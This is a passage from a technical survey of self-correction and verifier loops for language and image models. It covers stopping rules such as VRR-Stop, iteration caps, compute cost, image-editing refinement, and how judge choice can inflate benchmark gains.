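With two acceptances, another correction raises the chance of a right answer by 3.7 percentage points if the correction step's damage rate is 10%, but lowers it by 9.5 points if the rate is 30%. The loop should therefore correct again in the first case and stop in the second, whereas a majority rule would stop in both because the votes are the same.

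After a correction, the loop needs a new starting probability:

new p = b × (1 − damage rate) + (1 − b) × repair rate

For the answer with b = 0.66 and a damage rate of 10%, this is 0.70. If the corrected answer again gets two votes out of three, b rises to just under 0.75 and the loop corrects once more. A third result of two out of three raises b to 0.79, so the loop stops.

The formula also shows when stopping at the first acceptance is too early. With one vote per round, an answer accepted at the first check has b = 0.82, which is high enough to stop. An answer rejected at the first check and accepted at the second has b = 0.67, so another correction would help on average. Checking the same answer again may be better, because a check can't make a right answer wrong. A second acceptance would raise b to 0.86, and a rejection would lower it to 0.23. VRR-Stop doesn't include this option,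 because it fixes the number of votes per round and only compares stopping with making one more correction. A builder who wants to save money can require a minimum gain from another correction, which lowers the value of b needed to stop.

### Calibrating VRR-Stop

VRR-Stop needs five numbers: the two verifier error rates, the repair and damage rates, and the share of first answers that are right. *Calibration* means estimating them before using the loop.

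Wu and colleagues estimate the verifier's error rates without labels showing which answers are right. They randomly sample many verdicts on each answer. If the verifier works, right answers get many acceptances and wrong ones get few, so the counts form two groups. A program can then estimate each group's acceptance rate.

Estimating the other numbers requires labeled data. Wu and colleagues used at most 300 pairs of answers from before and after a correction, and they ran the correction on every answer regardless of the verdict. Rates measured only on rejected answers would not cover the cases where VRR-Stop sometimes corrects an answer that most of the votes accepted.

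A builder with 300 labelled pages of accounts doesn't need the label-free method, because running the verifier on those pages and counting its mistakes gives both error rates directly. The builder also has to measure the error rates this way if the verifier is a fixed program, since it always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

Even 300 examples leave the boundary uncertain. If 180 first answers are right and 120 are wrong, and the measured damage and repair rates are 10% and 30%, the true boundary could plausibly lie between about 0.65 and 0.85. With three votes, this uncertainty affects only answers with two acceptances, because the other values of b are far from the boundary. A wrong choice for those answers also lowers expected accuracy only slightly, since a correction changes it little when b is close to the boundary.

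### How VRR-Stop performed

The experiments covered school and competition maths, programming, and calls to software tools, but none used images. Most tests deliberately made corrections harmful by changing numbers or conditions in the correction step's copy of the problem, while the verifier still saw the original. In one example, a charge for every 10 minutes became a charge for every 17 minutes.

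The table shows the percentage of final answers that were right. VRR-Guard is the fallback method described below.

| Setting | J | No correction | Five fixed rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Qwen2.5-3B, unaltered | 0.39 | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| School maths, Qwen2.5-3B, altered | 0.46 | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| School maths, Qwen2.5-7B, altered | 0.23 | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
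| School maths, Mistral-7B, altered | 0.18 | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| School maths, Llama-3-8B, altered | 0.03 | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| Competition maths | 0.22 or 0.77 | 79.8 | 15.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| Tool calls | 0.07 | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

The paper gives two different values of J for competition maths without explaining the difference.

The main claim for VRR-Stop is that it beat five fixed rounds of correction by 60.6 percentage points in the altered test with Qwen2.5-3B. This is true, but the damage rate in that test was 79%, so almost any rule that avoided corrections would have done much better than five rounds. VRR-Stop's advantage over making no correction was only 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to +4.8). Across the seven settings, it did better than no correction in two, equally well in two and worse in three.

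Some of that 2.2-point advantage may also be luck. When Wu and colleagues estimated the verifier's rates from labels, VRR-Stop scored 69.0%, slightly below the 70.0% for no correction. The label-free method had underestimated how often the verifier accepted wrong answers. This made the loop stop too soon, which happened to help because corrections were so harmful.

In the unaltered test with Qwen2.5-3B, the first correction fixed about 42% of wrong answers and made only 2% of right ones wrong. The boundary was therefore about 0.95, and five fixed rounds did best. VRR-Stop reached 84.5%, or 85.0% when it used the true rates, so poor calibration explains little of the gap between it and five fixed rounds. Votes that repeat the same mistakes may explain more, because they make wrong answers seem more likely to be right.

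The rates in this test also changed from round to round. The repair rate fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, probably because the easy errors were already gone. With a damage rate of 2%, that drop would lower the boundary from about 0.95 to 0.62. VRR-Stop used the first-round rates throughout, but a builder who plans several rounds should measure the rates for each one.

### When the verifier cannot tell right from wrong

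The label-free method failed with Llama-3-8B because J was close to zero. The verifier accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, so the votes did not form two distinct groups. The actual false rejection rate was 60.9%, but the method estimated it at 27% from 120 answers and 7.7% from 300, so more data made the estimate worse.

Suppose an answer gets three acceptances in eight votes, which is typical for this verifier whether the answer is right or wrong. With the true rates, the votes carry almost no information, so b stays at about 0.80, the share of first answers that were right. This is well above the boundary of 0.05, so the loop should stop. With the estimated rates, a right answer should almost never get so few acceptances, so b falls below 0.01. The loop then tries to correct an answer that is probably right, and corrections damaged 94% of right answers.

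Wu and colleagues explain the failure differently. They write that the calibration error made b too high, but by their own formula it made b too low. If b had been too high, the loop would have stopped early, which was best in this setting.

Their fallback, VRR-Guard, stores the first answer and replaces it only if a later one gets at least five more acceptances out of eight than the stored one. It returns the stored answer after the last round and doesn't estimate b. In the Llama test, VRR-Guard left 79.3% of answers right, close to the 80.3% for no correction. Keeping the answer with the most votes, without requiring a margin, left only about 34% right.

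The margin of five makes VRR-Guard very cautious. It can never replace an answer that has four acceptances, because a rival would need nine and the maximum is eight. At the running rates, right answers average 7.2 acceptances and wrong ones 2.4. This gap of 4.8 is smaller than the margin, so VRR-Guard would miss many real improvements. It also runs every round before returning an answer, so it saves no computation. Wu and colleagues chose the margin using the same seven settings in which they report its results, so it may work less well elsewhere.

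To choose between the two methods, the builder also needs labeled answers, to compare how often the verifier accepts right and wrong ones. If the two rates are nearly the same, VRR-Guard is safer than VRR-Stop. If corrections also do more harm than good, returning the first answer is simpler and uses less compute. Wu and colleagues tested the two methods separately on saved runs, so switching between them during a loop is untested.

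### Applying the rule to images

The arithmetic of VRR-Stop would be the same for images, but its assumption of independent votes is harder to defend. If, as before, half of the wrong answers about the accounts pages come from misreadings that the verifier repeats every time, those answers always get three acceptances out of three. The probability that an answer with three acceptances is right then falls from 0.98 to 0.68. A unanimous vote would therefore be weaker evidence than two acceptances out of three, for which the probability is 0.79 because a repeated misreading never produces a split vote.

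The repair rate would vary in the same way, and a single rate for all wrong answers would hide that variation. If the model repeats the misreading during correction, another round will not fix it, even though b is below the usual boundary of 0.75.

The builder can measure the effect of correction more directly by collecting three votes on each of 300 labelled pages, correcting every answer, and grouping the pages by their number of acceptances. The loop should correct answers with a given number of acceptances if correction raised accuracy in that group, and stop if correction lowered it. With this method, the builder does not have to assume that votes are independent or that all wrong answers are equally easy to repair. At the rates in the running example, about 66 of the 300 pages would have two acceptances, which is too few to reliably measure a gain of a few percentage points but enough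 to reveal a correction step that often makes right answers wrong.

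## Setting the iteration cap and counting the cost

A stopping rule ends the loop only if an answer satisfies it. If a stain hides the 2023 figure on an accounts page, a careful verifier will reject every answer, and a loop without an iteration cap will never end. The model may also alternate between wrong answers, giving the 2024 figure, then the 2022 figure, then the 2024 figure again, while the verifier rejects each one. If the model runs without random sampling and its prompt contains only the latest answer and critique, a single repeat means the loop will cycle forever. Stopping on an unchanged answer doesn't catch this, because that rule compares each answer only with the one before it. A program that stores every rejected answer can end the loop when one of them recurs.

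A few pages with no readable answer can also account for most of the model calls. If 20 of 1,000 pages are like this and the cap is 100 rounds, they use about 4,000 calls. The other 980 need about three calls each, or about 2,900 in total.

### Caps in published loops

Most multimodal loops stop after two to five rounds, and some allow ten. *Thinking in Blender* (2026), a system that rebuilds a picture as a 3D scene, allows up to five rounds for geometry, three each for materials and composition, and two for lighting. These caps are meant to stop refinement from getting worse as earlier attempts pile up in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who built ViVerBench, allowed up to ten edits per generated image but did not compare other caps. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), a later verifier for generated images, has the same limit.

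| Loop | Cap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tripathy and Krishnan (drawing boxes) | 2 | Fixed in advance; both corrections together lowered accuracy |
| Gautam and Harit (tables) | 3 | Measured: most of the gain came in the first one or two rounds |
| *Coherent Multimodal Reasoning* (everyday scenes) | 3 | Measured: 60.1% at first, 62.5% after one round, 63.2% after two, little gain after that |
| Lee and colleagues (invented content) | 3 | Measured: small further gains in the second and third rounds |
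| Liao and colleagues (naming regions) | 5, or 3 for GPT-4V | Accuracy reported for every round, but no case made for 5 |
| *Thinking in Blender* (3D scenes) | 2 to 5 | Concern about long prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues, *OmniVerifier-M1* (generated images) | 10 | Fixed in advance |

The three caps of 3 therefore have the best support, though Lee and colleagues' score was still rising slightly when they stopped.

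Other studies also found that the first round helps most. In *From Stages to States* (2026), a model repeatedly re-evaluates and updates its reasoning. On M³CoT, a set of multi-step questions with images, one round added 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and the best round added 2.2 to 4.9. *AutoPresent* (2025), a system for making presentation slides, scored 56.3 on one type of request before refinement, and 59.5, 60.1 and 59.4 after one, two and three rounds. *RECODE* (2025) turns a chart into code, redraws the chart from the code and corrects the differences. It improved with each round and reached 95% accuracy after two.

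A better verifier makes later rounds more useful. In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 gained 2.3 points between the first and fifth rounds with its own yes-or-no checks, but 7.8 points with perfect feedback. More rounds can also lower the score. GPT-4V reached 43.2% after two rounds of its own checks, then fell to 42.4% after the third.

### Counting the calls

A full round consists of one check and one correction, so K full rounds cost

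calls = 1 + 2K

where the 1 is the first answer. Gautam and Harit put K at about 1.5 on average, which gives four calls per question. But a round that ends in acceptance has no correction. An answer that passes its first check costs two calls, and one that passes its third check costs six. If each check uses three votes, a full round costs four calls instead of two.

In the running example of 1,000 accounts pages, a loop with up to three checks and two corrections makes 1,000 calls for first answers, 1,495 for checks and 495 for corrections, or about 3.0 calls per question. The average number of checks is 1.5, and using that as K in the formula would overstate the number of calls by a third.

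The table shows how the cap changes the result if the loop returns its latest answer when none has passed:

| Checks allowed | Calls per question | Right answers returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 600 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 678 |
| 3 | 2.99 | 719 |
| 4 | 3.14 | 740 |
| 5 | 3.22 | 750 |
| No cap | 3.29 | 760 |

A single check uses extra calls but adds no right answers, because no correction follows it. After that, the gains shrink, but so does the number of extra calls, since fewer questions remain in the loop. Going from two checks to three adds 41 right answers for 310 calls, and going from four to five adds 10 for 75, which is about 7.5 calls per extra right answer in both cases. To judge whether later rounds are worth running, the builder therefore has to compare the right answers gained with the calls used, since a flattening accuracy curve alone is not enough.

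When the repair rate falls, later rounds need more calls for each extra right answer. In the unaltered maths test by Wu and colleagues, who proposed VRR-Stop, the rate fell to 3.2% by the fifth round. If the third correction in the running example repaired only 3.2% of wrong answers, that correction and the fourth check would together take about 90 calls per extra right answer.

A majority vote over three samples also takes three calls, but they can run at the same time, while each call in a loop has to wait for the previous one. Some questions in the example need six calls in a row. Liao and colleagues warn that this delay makes such loops less practical where users need a quick answer.

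The loop gets 719 questions right, and the vote can do better or worse depending on how the samples fail. If each sample independently has a 60% chance of being right, the vote gets 648 right when all wrong answers agree, and 744 when no two wrong answers agree and the program breaks ties at random. If the model always gets the same 600 questions right and the other 400 wrong, voting doesn't improve accuracy.

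*Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* compared the two methods on MathVista, the set of visual maths problems (accuracy in %):

| Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.3 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Mulberry 8B | 59.7 | 70.6 | 57.8 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 63.0 | 73.5 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.1 | 84.4 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.5 | 68.3 | 73.0 |

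Voting beat refinement by more than ten points for each small open model but lost by about five for both closed models. These models are now old, but the difference is a good reason to test voting before building a refinement loop, especially with a small model.

Gautam and Harit also compare the loop with fine-tuning, which has a high initial cost but then needs only one call per question. A loop that makes four calls per question uses three more than the fine-tuned model. If labels are free and training on one example costs as much as two or three calls, fine-tuning on 10,000 pages breaks even after about 7,000 to 10,000 questions. If each label costs as much as 100 calls, breaking even takes more than 300,000 questions. Gautam and Harit conclude that the loop is cheaper in most real deployments, but a service that handles 5,000 pages a day would pass even that higher break-even point in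 about ten weeks. The calculation leaves out any difference in accuracy.

### The ceiling on repeated correction

The simplest alternative to a verifier is to correct every answer a fixed number of times. Two corrections take three calls per question, the same as the loop with three checks, but leave 696 answers right instead of 719. This comparison assumes that the repair and damage rates are the same whether or not a verifier selects which answers to correct.

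Correcting every answer moves accuracy towards the VRR-Stop boundary, which therefore acts as a ceiling. In the running example the ceiling is 750 right answers. The number of right answers goes from 600 to 660, 696 and 718, so the distance to the ceiling shrinks from 150 to 90, 54 and 32. Each round leaves 60% of the previous distance. In general,

share right after t rounds = u − r^t (u − starting share)

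where u is the ceiling and

r = 1 − repair rate − damage rate

The loop with a verifier can exceed the ceiling, reaching 760 in the table, because most right answers leave the loop before a correction can make them wrong.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this curve and tested it on eight text models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from a single correction and used them to predict the next rounds. The predictions closely matched the results of five actual rounds. Llama-3-8B's accuracy always approached the same final value, even when they set its starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%.

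A model that starts above u falls towards it, although Yang and colleagues call u an upper bound. This happened when they used the prompt "Are you sure?" with Llama-3-8B on school maths, because the prompt made the model abandon right answers. They suggest trying several prompts and choosing the one with the highest u. A builder also has to check how quickly accuracy approaches u. A prompt with a repair rate of 3% and a damage rate of 0.5% has a u of 86%, but it would raise accuracy only from 60% to about 62% after two rounds.

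In the theory, a perfect verifier never sends a right answer for correction, so the damage rate is zero and the ceiling is 100%. In the running example, two corrections would leave 804 answers right. Yang and colleagues tested this case with oracle stopping, which ends the loop as soon as the answer is correct. Their test shows the value of a perfect verifier but not how to get one.

The smooth curve depends on constant rates. Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama-3-8B, but Wu and colleagues found a falling repair rate. In another test by Wu and colleagues, accuracy rose from 45% to 87% in two rounds. They began altering the correction step's copy of the problem in round three, and accuracy fell to 12% by round six. No one could have predicted that collapse by measuring a single round.

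A stable answer isn't necessarily a good one either. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised the abstracts of research papers, and its edits shrank along a similar exponential curve until the text barely changed. The paper suggests stopping at that point. This reduces the number of calls on writing tasks, but a stable answer doesn't show that a figure from an accounts page is right.

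### Payoff minus cost

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) treats the number of rounds as a trade-off between quality and money. Each answer has a score x between 0 and 1. Stopping gives a payoff of βx, where β is the value of a perfect score, and each further round costs c. The aim is to maximise the average payoff minus the total cost, with at most N rounds.

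The solution uses a Bellman equation, which compares the value of stopping now with the value of continuing and then making the best choices:

V_k(x) = max{ βx, −c + E[V_(k+1)(x′)] }

V_k(x) is the value of a score x after k rounds. The first option is to stop and receive the payoff. The second is to run another round at its cost and continue from the new score, x′. E is the average over the scores that round might produce. The loop has to stop at the cap of N rounds, so V_N(x) = βx, and a program can calculate the earlier values by working backwards from there.

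The best policy is to continue while the score is below a single threshold and stop once it reaches or exceeds it. This follows from two properties that Hammar and colleagues observed in their data: a higher current score leads to a higher expected next score, and the expected improvement shrinks as the score rises. If another round is not worth its cost at one score, it is not worth it at any higher score. Because the loop also keeps its best answer, the score never falls back below the threshold, so the threshold is the same in every round before the cap.

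Hammar and colleagues find the threshold by simulation, but their proof implies that it is the score at which β times the expected improvement from one more round equals c. If a perfect score is worth 20 cents and a round costs 1 cent, the loop should continue only when the expected improvement is more than 0.05. If answers scoring 0.6 improve by 0.08 on average and answers scoring 0.8 improve by 0.03, the loop should continue at 0.6 and stop at 0.8.

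One experiment tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1 on 50 programming tasks, with ten rounds each. The score was zero if the code failed its tests and otherwise depended on the code's running time and memory use. Most of the improvement came in the first three to four rounds, while cost rose roughly linearly, by 0.25 to 1 cent per round.

On 50 new tasks, the threshold gave a higher payoff minus cost than one to six fixed rounds or an earlier adaptive rule, for all three models and all four values of β. Part of this advantage came at the lowest β, where a perfect score was worth one cent, the cost of a single round with Haiku. Refinement could not pay for itself there, but the fixed alternatives all required at least one round.

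The method needs a trustworthy score. Running code against tests provides one, but a VLM judging its own reading of a table may not. If the scores contain random errors, a loop that keeps the highest-scoring answer will favour answers whose scores are too high. The recorded score can then rise from round to round while the answers get worse. Hammar and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work.

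For answers that are simply right or wrong, a builder can add cost to the VRR-Stop boundary instead. Wu and colleagues give the formula: correct only while the probability that the answer is right is below

(repair rate − minimum gain) / (repair rate + damage rate)

The minimum gain is the number of calls in a round divided by the value of a right answer, measured in calls. A round with three votes per check uses four calls. If a right answer is worth 80 calls, the minimum gain is 0.05 and the boundary falls from 0.75 to 0.625. An answer accepted by two of the three votes has a 66% chance of being right, so it is then good enough to return.

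### What to return at the cap

If no answer has passed verification when the loop reaches its cap, the loop can return the first, last or best answer, decline to answer, or refer the question to a person.

The first answer is safest when corrections often do harm. Tripathy and Krishnan's model, after supervised training, placed 79.6% of its first boxes correctly but only 64.0% of its last ones, which took three times as many passes. Wu and colleagues compared several choices in their altered maths test with Qwen2.5-3B, where corrections were very harmful:

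| Answer returned | Right (%) |
|---|---|
| First answer | 70.0 |
| Answer with the most acceptances | 69.6 |
| First answer accepted by a majority | 69.0 |
| Last answer accepted by a majority | 50.4 |
| Fifth correction | 11.6 |

Returning the last answer is better when corrections help, as in the unaltered version of the same test. Returning the highest-scoring answer is a compromise, but it requires scores that the loop can compare across rounds. *COMFYCLAW* (2026), which refines image-generation workflows, returns the image with the highest score whether the loop ends at its threshold or at its cap. With only a yes-or-no verdict per round, all rejected answers score the same, so the loop cannot pick the best one.

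In the running example, 76 questions have no accepted answer after three checks. The first answer is right for about 3 of them and the latest for about 5. Correcting each answer once more and returning it unchecked would give about 26 right answers and take only 76 more calls. The pseudocode at the start does this when the cap is three. It is the best of the three options, but about two in three of the answers would still be wrong. Declining to answer is better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

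Referring the 76 rejected answers to a person is a good use of that person's time, because 70 of them are wrong. If the person reads every page correctly, the total rises to about 790 right answers. Reviewing the 79 answers accepted at the third check would catch only 30 errors. The loop should therefore return its reason for stopping along with the answer, so that the next program or person can tell whether the answer was accepted or the loop ran out of rounds.

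## Loops that check and edit generated images

Suppose a user asks an image model for three red mugs on a shelf, and the model draws four. A verifier checks the picture against the request and rejects it. Its critique has to be an instruction that an image editor can follow, such as "Remove the mug on the far right." The editor makes the change, and the verifier checks the new picture.

Zhang and colleagues, who built ViVerBench, point out that words about atmosphere or style have no single correct rendering, so an overly strict verifier can find fault with almost any image. In a loop, each false fault it reports triggers an unnecessary edit.

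Edits can also spoil parts of the picture that were right. An editor that removes an unwanted fourth mug may also turn the cat brown. Suppose a picture meets nine of ten requirements, and an edit always fixes the tenth but has an independent 2% chance of spoiling each of the other nine. The edit then has about a 17% chance of spoiling at least one of them.

### OmniVerifier-TTS step by step

Zhang and colleagues built their loop, OmniVerifier-TTS, around OmniVerifier-7B, a verifier they trained from Qwen2.5-VL 7B. TTS stands for test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each request. The loop edits instead of redrawing because often only a small part of a picture is wrong:

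1. The image model generates a picture from the request.
2. OmniVerifier returns true or false, with an explanation.
3. If the verdict is false, OmniVerifier also rewrites its explanation as an edit prompt.
4. The image model edits the picture according to that prompt.
5. OmniVerifier checks the result. The loop ends at the first "true" or after ten refinement steps.

The researchers tested it with Alibaba's open model Qwen-Image and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. T2I-ReasonBench scores pictures that take some reasoning to produce, such as an illustration of an idiom, from 0 to 100. GenEval++ measures the percentage of pictures with the right counts, colours and positions.

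| Set-up | Qwen-Image, T2I-ReasonBench | Qwen-Image, GenEval++ | GPT-Image-1, T2I-ReasonBench | GPT-Image-1, GenEval++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture, no check | 55.5 | 67.5 | 76.8 | 68.9 |
| Loop with untrained Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.8 | 69.3 |
| Best of 10, chosen by OmniVerifier | 58.1 | 69.3 | 78.1 | 70.0 |
| Loop with OmniVerifier | 59.2 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 72.1 |

The untrained verifier produced 40% to 50% of the full gain on T2I-ReasonBench but less than a fifth of it on GenEval++. It also lowered Qwen-Image's score for counting objects from 90% to 85%. With the trained verifier, no category score fell for either model, even though that verifier judges only 65.3% of ViVerBench items correctly, which corresponds to a J of about 0.31.

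The GenEval++ gains amount to a small number of pictures. All the benchmark's category scores are multiples of 2.5%, which implies 40 requests in each of seven categories. If so, the loop's gain for Qwen-Image is 12 pictures out of 280, and its lead over best-of-10 is seven pictures.

The loop took about 47% as long as best-of-10 because it generated fewer images per request. The quality comparison may also have put best-of-10 at a disadvantage, because OmniVerifier had to pick the winner by comparing images in pairs, but it was trained to give true-or-false verdicts on one case at a time.

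### When to edit and when to start again

A drawing with one wrong label needs an edit, but one with the wrong layout may be easier to redraw. Chen and colleagues built SciGen-Verifier for scientific drawings. Their loop regenerates the whole picture if the verifier's editing instruction lists three or more corrections or contains words that call for a complete redraw. Otherwise, it makes a local edit. The loop runs for at most ten steps, counting the first picture as step 1.

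They ran this loop with four verifiers on GenExam, a set of exam questions that ask for a drawing, using Alibaba's Wan2.6 image models. They also tested each verifier on their own benchmark, and the table includes those results. "Usable instructions" is the percentage of wrong drawings for which the verifier gave the right verdict, a valid explanation and an instruction that would fix the drawing.

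| Verifier | Right verdicts (%) | Usable instructions (%) | GenExam, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.4 | 56.5 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.0 | 64.8 | 59.0 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| SciGen-Verifier 8B | 86.3 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 79.5 | 54.0 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 62.6 |

With SciGen-Verifier, the score rose from 58.7 to 63.5 overall but fell at steps 2 and 4. The score fell at step 2 with all four verifiers, so a loop that allowed only one correction would have done worse than no loop. In most of the question-answering loops, by contrast, the first correction helped most.

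The scores at step 1 differ by up to 0.7 points, even though no verifier has influenced the image yet, so the final gap of 1.4 points between Gemini and SciGen-Verifier is weak evidence that one is the better verifier.

OmniVerifier-7B, which was trained on everyday pictures, correctly judged 58.7% of the scientific drawings and gave usable instructions for only 9.4% of those that contained errors. A verifier that works on photographs may therefore fail on circuit diagrams.

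In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026) let the critic choose, after each picture, whether to stop, continue editing, go back to the previous picture and edit that one differently, or start again with an added instruction. They compared this loop with generating the same number of pictures in parallel and picking the best.

The loop's advantage over parallel sampling grew with the number of requirements. On ConceptMix, which combines several concepts in one request, Qwen-Image had a budget of 16 pictures. When requests added one concept, it produced a fully correct picture 96.1% of the time with the loop and 92.8% with parallel sampling. With seven, the figures were 64.3% and 49.6%. Two parallel loops with half the budget each did slightly better, at 66.5%. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that if a model can't satisfy every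 requirement in one pass, more samples won't help, whereas a loop can fix a few requirements at a time.

### UniT and going back to an earlier picture

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *UniT*, trained a single model to generate pictures, judge them and edit them. They started from Bagel, an open model that handles both text and images. The training examples came from a loop of separate models, in which a VLM described the current picture, counted its objects, compared it with the request and chose one of three actions:

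- **Edit** the picture, with an instruction of 5 to 18 words about a single change.
- **Go back** to an earlier picture, identified by its number.
- **Declare the request satisfied**, listing the requirements the picture meets.

Going back undoes a harmful edit, provided the model notices the harm.

On OneIG-Bench, which measures how well pictures match requests, Bagel scored 0.764 before training. The trained model, UniT, scored 0.783 without extra rounds and 0.843 with ten, so most of the gain came from the rounds. The researchers forced UniT to complete all ten by suppressing any early ending and adding "Let's edit the image", so the score doesn't show whether it can detect when a picture is finished.

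On this benchmark, four rounds of UniT's loop matched the best of ten pictures generated in parallel, but the two methods used different judges. UniT judged its own pictures in the loop. The best parallel picture was chosen by HPSv3, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, so it could be a pleasing picture that ignored part of the request.

Some of UniT's failures began with a false rejection, and the unnecessary edit made the picture worse. In others, fixing one requirement broke another.

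Chen and colleagues could test only up to ten rounds because of limited GPU memory. They expect the gains to level off or reverse beyond that. They saw picture quality collapse when edits changed almost nothing, because each pass still added noise. They suggest skipping such rounds or regenerating the picture from scratch using the reasoning so far.

### Damage from repeated edits

According to *FreqEdit* (2025), FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image maintain image quality for about five successive edits and then degrade severely. Standard benchmarks can miss this because, according to *ACEdit* (2026), the published ones for repeated editing test only three to five edits in a row.

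Many editors process the entire picture again even when the instruction concerns one corner, so the damage can spread to other parts. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes a four-panel picture edited with Google's Nano Banana, in which an instruction about the bottom-left panel also changed a girl's expression in the top-left one. Editing can also shift a picture's colours. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-Image-1's pictures turn increasingly yellow, and *EdiVal-Agent* (2025) found that Qwen-Image-Edit's became brighter with each edit.

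A verifier that checks a picture only against the request will miss yellowing, since a yellowed picture still shows three mugs and a cat. Zhang and colleagues call the yellowing a matter of style that doesn't affect verification. Automatic quality scores don't reliably detect when pictures get worse, either. *Banana100* (2026) put pictures through 100 edits with Nano Banana Pro, and only 2 of 23 scores consistently reflected the decline in quality.

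The loop therefore needs a second check, which compares the edited picture with an earlier one to find changes that nobody requested. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) recommends including picture quality in the stopping rule and keeping an earlier picture if it was better. *Visual Generation in the New Era* suggests marking the area to be edited and copying everything else back from the earlier picture. This protects the cat when the edit removes a mug, but it can't work for a request to change the lighting of the whole room.

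Another solution is to apply every correction to the original picture. *EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with one that kept editing its own latest result, using 144 image-editing requests. Both methods used the same editor and judge and could make up to four edited pictures per request. The method that worked from the original made two separate edits and, if the judge rejected both, revised the prompt and made two more from the original. Five professional Photoshop editors preferred this method in 102 cases and repeated editing in 28, with 14 ties.

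This result appears to contradict that of Jaiswal and colleagues, whose loop beat parallel sampling by building on its own pictures. But the tasks differ, because an edited photograph has to stay faithful to its source, and a picture generated from text has no original to preserve. The winning method in *EditAgent* also still used rejections to revise its prompt. When editing a user's photograph, the loop should keep the critique but discard the failed edit.

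Retrying also has limits if the editor can't make the edit. A general editor produced no usable result for 256 of 600 test sets labelled by professional retouchers. Specialised tools, such as one for removing objects, succeeded on 175 of those 256.

Xu and colleagues also improved the judge by giving it close-ups, a map of what had changed, and measurements of colour and geometry. Qwen3.8-27B picked a usable edit 71.6% of the time when it scored each candidate alone, 73.6% when it saw them side by side, and 81.3% with this evidence. The evidence helped most with enhancements, where the right result looks much like the original. Side-by-side comparison alone lowered accuracy on enhancements from 65.0% to 36.8%, and the evidence raised it to 80.3%.

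### Spending less on easy edits

Qu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Scale to Speed*, also make separate edits of the source picture, but vary how many they make. Their system, ADE-CoT, first produces one edit and has a VLM score it. A low score suggests a difficult request, which gets a larger budget:

budget = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × (1 − score / top score)^γ

The second part is rounded up, and γ controls how fast the budget shrinks as the score rises. The paper sets γ to 0.15, so the budget shrinks slowly. With a minimum budget of 1, a maximum of 32 and a top score of 10, a first edit that scores 5 gets a budget of 29 edits, and one that scores 9 still gets 23.

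To save more computation, ADE-CoT previews each edit partway through generation and drops weak ones and near-duplicates. It then finishes the rest one at a time, most promising first, and has the VLM write and answer five yes-or-no questions about each result. The search stops once four edits have passed, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

With FLUX.1 Kontext, making all 32 edits took 896 generation steps per request, while ADE-CoT took 418. Quality rose slightly, from 6.64 to 6.70 out of 10. Most of the saving, 333 steps, came from abandoning poor candidates at the preview stage. The difficulty budget, whose formula is the easiest part to copy, saved 99 steps, and early stopping saved 46.

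### When the judge in the loop resembles the benchmark's judge

A model usually scores these benchmarks too. If that model makes the same mistakes as the verifier in the loop, the measured gain will be too large, because the loop selects images that the verifier scores highly.

The running example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose its 1,000 items are pictures. With three checks, the loop raises the number of right ones from 600 to 719:

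| Who scores the pictures | Counted as right before | Counted as right after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 600 | 719 | 119 |
| An independent judge with the verifier's error rates | 660 | 731 | 71 |
| The loop's own verifier, repeating its verdicts | 660 | 925 | 265 |

Scoring the images with an independent but imperfect judge understates the gain from the loop, while using the loop's own verifier gives more than twice the true gain. A judge related to the verifier would give an estimate between the two.

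In ADE-CoT's main test, the loop scored images with Qwen-VL-Max and the benchmark scored them with GPT-4.1, but both followed the same scoring instructions, VIE-Score. Another benchmark used to test ADE-CoT relies on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, and the loop also uses CLIP to drop weak previews. Zhang and colleagues don't name the model that scored T2I-ReasonBench, so readers can't tell how closely it resembles OmniVerifier.

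Jaiswal and colleagues deliberately used a weaker model in the loop (Gemini 2.5 Flash) than the benchmarks used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro or an OpenAI model). Human evaluators also preferred the loop's images to those generated in parallel, by 58.7% to 41.3%. For UniT, three annotators rated the results of sequences of three edits, and the trained model's score rose from 2.26 out of 10 without extra rounds to 4.26 with four rounds per edit. Because people judged these results, the gains can't come from the loop's model and a judge model sharing a blind spot.

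SciGen-Verifier tests its benchmark for a related bias. The model that judged editing instructions belonged to the Seed family, as did two of the models under test. It agreed with human experts on 94.3% of outputs from Seed models and 94.8% of the others, so it showed no sign of favouring Seed models. A builder can run a similar test by having people label a few hundred pictures, half first attempts and half the loop's final results. If the benchmark's judge wrongly approves more of the final results than of the first attempts, the measured gain is too high.

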